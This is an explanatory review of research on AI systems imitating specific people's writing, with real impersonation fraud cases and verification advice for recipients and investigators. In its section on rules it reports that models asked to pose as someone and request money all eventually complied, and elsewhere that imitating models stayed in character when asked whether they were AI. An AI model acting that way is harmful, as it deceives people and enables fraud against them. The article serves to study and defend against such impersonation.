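In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested acquaintances with what they call the Personal Imitation Game. A judge chats by text with two people who appear only as X and Y. One is a friend of the judge, and the other is a mutual friend pretending to be that person. After at most ten minutes, the judge has to say which is which.

The researchers first ran the game with ten groups of three people who knew each other well. Everyone played each role once, which made 30 rounds. The players discussed a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could not ask personal questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?"

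The judges picked the right person in 17 of the 30 rounds, about what guessing would produce. They were overconfident, with an average confidence of 80 percent. Even those who chose wrongly averaged 72 percent.

Knowing someone well can help a judge recognise an impostor, but it also helps the impostor imitate that person. The judges in the closest group were wrong every time, while those in the next two closest groups were always right. With so few groups, this could be chance. In interviews, most groups said they had relied on word choice, habits such as typos and emojis, and how diligent and sociable the person seemed.

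### A system built on ten years of messages

The researchers then built a system to impersonate the paper's lead author. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, and drew on his message archive from 2013 to 2024, a personality test and a short autobiography. The archive held 434,085 messages, and he had written 39 percent of them. The judges, 20 of his friends and colleagues, thought all the players were human.

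In ten rounds, the system and one of the author's friends both imitated the author, and the judges chose the system seven times. In 20 other rounds, the system competed against the author himself, and the judges chose him 13 times.

Neither result differs reliably from chance. A judge who flips a coin in each of ten rounds can produce 1,024 equally likely sequences of choices. Of these, 120 contain exactly seven choices of the system, 45 contain eight, 10 contain nine and 1 contains ten, so the probability of seven or more is

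(120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 0.17

An equally lopsided result in the friend's favour would have been just as surprising, so we double this probability to get p = 0.34. The same calculation for 13 or more out of 20 gives 0.13, which doubles to p = 0.26. Researchers usually want p to be below 0.05.

| Judges chose | Result | p | 95% confidence interval | Needed for p < 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
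| The real person over a friend | 17 of 30 | 0.58 | 39–73% | 21 of 30 |
| The system over a friend | 7 of 10 | 0.34 | 40–89% | 9 of 10 |
| The author over the system | 13 of 20 | 0.26 | 43–82% | 15 of 20 |

The last interval is compatible both with judges who can't tell the author from the system and with judges who are right four times out of five. So the experiment doesn't show that the system imitates the author better than his friends do, or that it is as convincing as he is.

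The design also makes the results hard to interpret. The author had to hold two conversations at once while each copy of the system held only one, which may have made him less convincing. But the judges had already read the system's messages in an earlier round, which may have helped them. The system also imitated only one person.

The system's mistakes are more informative than its score. It copied the author's habits but overused or misplaced them. Judges noticed too many emojis, the same greeting three times in the same format, and a catchphrase at the start of a chat when the author usually puts it at the end. One judge insulted the system and became suspicious when it didn't push back. It may have failed to do so because the researchers had instructed it to stay on topic. Someone checking a message should therefore look at how often and where a habit appears, because the habit itself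 is easy to copy.

Even so, when the researchers asked afterwards, only six of the 20 judges said they had suspected that any player might be an AI.

### Acquaintances and strangers

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison of acquaintances with strangers in *Individual Turing Test*. They used ten years of one volunteer's private messages to build five versions of a system based on a small open model. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years then saw 60 questions, each with the volunteer's real reply and five generated ones, and ranked the replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Five strangers did the same after reading a basic profile of the volunteer.

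The friends ranked the real reply first more often than any generated one, but the strangers did not. The strangers significantly preferred the replies from one version of the system to the real ones. One question was whether the volunteer preferred the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of smaller ones. The real reply begins "Big cities", while one generated reply says that both have their appeal and asks "What about you?" The strangers could not know that the volunteer would just answer the question.

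Strangers could only judge which reply seemed plausible for someone with that education and work history, so fooling them is weak evidence of a good imitation. The experiment was small, however, and the friends saw single replies and couldn't ask follow-up questions.

The test also separated style from content. Fine-tuning on the messages helped most with everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter, while looking up old messages helped more with opinions. The friends were most convinced by versions that used both methods.

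In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) let people ask follow-up questions. The 114 participants each chatted for three minutes at a time with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person, then decided which it was. The models imitated 12 people.

| Chat partner | Judged to be the real person |
| --- | --- |
| Best prompted model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 25% |
| Best fine-tuned model (Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights) | 44% |
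| The real person | 71% |

Participants took the fine-tuned model for the real person in 44 percent of its chats. This is more worrying because they also took the real person for an AI in 29 percent of that person's chats. If half the chats had been with the model and half with the real person, participants would have been right only 63 percent of the time.

All the judges in *IMPersona* knew the person being imitated, so the study can't confirm that strangers are easier to fool. Judges who often texted the person were better at spotting the model, as were those with more experience of AI. Closeness by itself made no detectable difference, so a brother who rarely texts may be easier to deceive than a colleague who texts every day. Most participants were computer science students, so other people might do worse.

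Questions about recent events or the local weather worked better than asking "Are you AI?", which failed because the models stayed in character. Many models can now search the web, so a question about last night's football match has become a weaker test. A question about something the asker and the real person did together last week is probably better.

In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer questions from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* in the name of people who had appeared on it. A representative sample of 948 people in the UK rated these answers as more authentic than the real ones. Participants also found the real answers, which were given live on television, less coherent and less relevant, so some of them may have mistaken polish for authenticity. The gap in authenticity ratings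 fell from 0.66 to 0.22 standard deviations when participants saw both answers side by side.

### Forensic software

Investigators can run authorship verification software on a disputed text. For court, forensic linguists often convert the result into a likelihood ratio:

LR = p(evidence | the named person wrote the text) / p(evidence | someone else wrote it)

A ratio above 1 supports the named person, and a ratio below 1 supports someone else. A ratio near 1 says little either way.

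Zeng and Nini (2026) tested six authorship verification methods in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*. They gave GPT-4o samples of people's emails, text messages or tweets and had it rewrite another person's text in each author's style. They tried four kinds of prompt, from a single sentence to a plan in several stages.

The impersonations mostly failed. On average, the likelihood ratios favoured a different author for nearly every combination of method, prompt and type of text, although results from one method, AdHominem, were often inconclusive. The evidence against the impersonated person being the author was strongest for tweets and weakest for emails. Elaborate prompts did not consistently improve the impersonations.

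Imitated emails did much better in *Catch Me If You Can?*, but its verifier probably relied mostly on subject matter. Zeng and Nini used the same source text for every author within each type of text, and masked the content words for three of the six methods.

Some methods did better on AI impersonations than on ordinary texts by other people. With emails, LUAR, a style embedding, correctly rejected a 69 percent larger share of the impersonations than of the texts other people had written. The difference is that large partly because LUAR did poorly on other people's emails. It must have correctly rejected fewer than 60 percent of them, since a share can't exceed 100 percent.

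Zeng and Nini suggest that the improvement arose because people tend to repeat their favourite words and phrases, while GPT-4o's texts had a more varied vocabulary. Embeddings may therefore react partly to signs of machine writing, rather than to the absence of the named person's style. If so, they might also reject an email that Leila really sent but had polished with a chatbot.

The test covered one older model and an impostor with little technical skill. Gupta and Ishihara cite research in which stronger attacks succeeded against some verification systems. Zeng and Nini also used no human judges, so a text their software rejected might still have fooled Tom.

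### What did the work in real cases

Impostors used other people's accounts long before language models existed. Zeng and Nini describe two British murder cases, from 2001 and 2005, in which the killers used their victims' phones to text the families. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie in 2012 and emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists could still tell the two apart because Debbie's semicolons had a different grammatical function from his, and this helped to expose him.

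In the best-known case involving AI, someone posed as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio in 2025. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, according to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. At least two of them received voicemails on the messaging app Signal. The messages imitated both Rubio's voice and his writing style, according to the Washington Post report in The Nightly's *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign*. The Week's *AI scammer fakes Rubio messages to top officials* reports that the Signal account's display name was marco.rubio@state.gov. No public evidence shows that the writing style determined whether recipients believed the messages, and a foreign minister may never have received a text from the real Rubio to compare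 them with.

In a case they made public in November 2026, US prosecutors accuse three men of using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers and steal about $129 million from companies (CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* (2026)). The men often targeted accounting departments, according to the Associated Press' *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (2026). They allegedly imitated voices or images on calls, so writing style was at most a small part of the scheme. The men were arrested in Europe and are awaiting extradition, and no court has yet tested the charges.

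The FBI has warned that scammers used AI-generated videos of its senior officials to send people to copies of its complaints website (SC Media, *FBI warns of scammers impersonating agency online*, 2026). Before the midterm elections, it also warned of scams that used candidates' cloned voices (Markovic, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*, 2026).

The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) reports nearly 61,000 complaints about such scams between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion, or about $26,000 per complaint. The notice doesn't include a count of scams that involved AI. Most of the scams began with a phone call, often from a number that looked like a real official one. The victims had usually never dealt with the supposed official, so they couldn't compare the scammer's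 style with that person's.

None of these sources documents a case in which AI-imitated writing style was decisive. Style may matter more often than reported, because victims are more likely to remember a voice or a name than punctuation. For now, the evidence supports checking the account and the request before analysing the writing style.

### What a recipient should do

1. **Wait before acting.** Urgency, secrecy and a request to switch to another app are all reasons to check. The FBI notes that scammers often tell victims not to talk to family, friends or their bank.
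2. **Look at the full address or number.** A display name proves nothing, because anyone can choose one. A correct address or number is only weak evidence, since scammers can fake both.
3. **Confirm through a second channel.** Tom should call Leila on a number he already has. For a government agency, he should find the number on its official website and ignore any contact details in the message.
4. **Use something the impostor is unlikely to know.** GovTech suggests that officials agree on a code word with their colleagues. They should do so in person, because an impostor with access to their messages could read it there.
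5. **If doubts remain, refuse.** Tom should keep the message and warn Leila. If he has already paid, he should contact the bank immediately and report the fraud.

The second channel has to be independent of the first. In the murder cases, a call to the victim's phone would have reached the killer, so the family would have needed to see the victim in person or ask someone who had.

Strange wording is a good reason to check who wrote a message, but checking is worthwhile even when the wording sounds familiar. The judges in the Personal Imitation Game were confident even when they were wrong, and unlike most people reading email between meetings, they were looking for an impostor.

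Software that detects AI-written text does little to help a recipient recognise impersonation, because it doesn't identify the sender. Suppose Tom's company receives 1,000 emails that appear to come from colleagues. One is an AI-written impersonation, and colleagues used AI to write 300 of the others. A perfect detector would flag 301 emails, 300 of them genuine. It would also miss every impostor who writes without AI. Real detectors are less accurate, and they missed nearly all the fine-tuned imitations of novelists described earlier.

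AI-written messages from real accounts will probably become more common. Wellyanto and colleagues note that OpenAI released a plugin in August 2026 that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple messages. A text that sounds slightly unlike a friend may therefore have been written by the friend's own assistant.

### What an investigator should do

An investigator has more time than Tom and can usually get records that he can't.

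1. **Preserve the originals.** A screenshot omits the technical data that shows where an email came from. The FBI asks victims for the scammer's contact details, the messages themselves and all payment records.
2. **Find out who controlled the account.** Login records and phone data may settle the question without any analysis of style.
3. **Collect suitable samples.** They should be the same kind of text as the disputed message and come from the same period. If there are suspects, the investigator needs samples from them as well.
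4. **Test the method first.** It should be able to separate genuine texts by these people, and also recognise texts that the named person wrote with AI help.
5. **Use several methods and look at the details.** The Starbuck case turned on how each writer used semicolons, which a simple count would have missed.
6. **Search for copied sentences.** A disputed email that repeats whole sentences from old ones may match too well.

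The investigator then has to combine the style analysis with the other evidence. If the two are independent, the rule is

final odds = odds from the other evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the software gives a ratio of 1/20 for the email to Tom, which counts against Leila as the author. If the other evidence is evenly balanced, the odds that she wrote it are 1 to 20, a probability of about 5 percent. But if login records make it 100 times more likely that she wrote it than that someone else did, the combined odds are 100 × 1/20 = 5 to 1, a probability of about 83 percent. Because the conclusion depends on the other evidence too, a report that gives only the software's ratio is incomplete.

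### Rules against impersonation

AI companies generally forbid deceptive impersonation, but their models don't always follow the rule. Many of the models that Shi and colleagues tested refused a direct request to pose as someone and ask for money, but all of them eventually complied. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may refuse more reliably. ChatGPT's refusals to write in the style of named authors protect published writers but don't obviously help someone like Leila.

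Criminal law already covers much of the harm, whatever tool the impostor uses. The charges in the $129 million case include wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). WBAP's *From Fake CEO Calls To Garland Police Briefings* (2026) reports that some newer measures, including Texas laws and a new Justice Department task force, address voice-cloning fraud.

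Wellyanto and colleagues also want to protect the private messages that make close imitation possible. Their own archive included messages from or to 2,949 other people, who had not explicitly agreed to its use. They suggest that when someone connects a shared conversation to an AI, the messaging platform should notify the other person and let them refuse. This would restrain companies and honest users, but it would not stop someone who had stolen an archive.

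They also propose letting people demand the removal of unauthorised AI copies of themselves, much as copyright owners can with copied work. This could stop a public chatbot that keeps posing as someone, but it would come too late for Tom if he had already paid.
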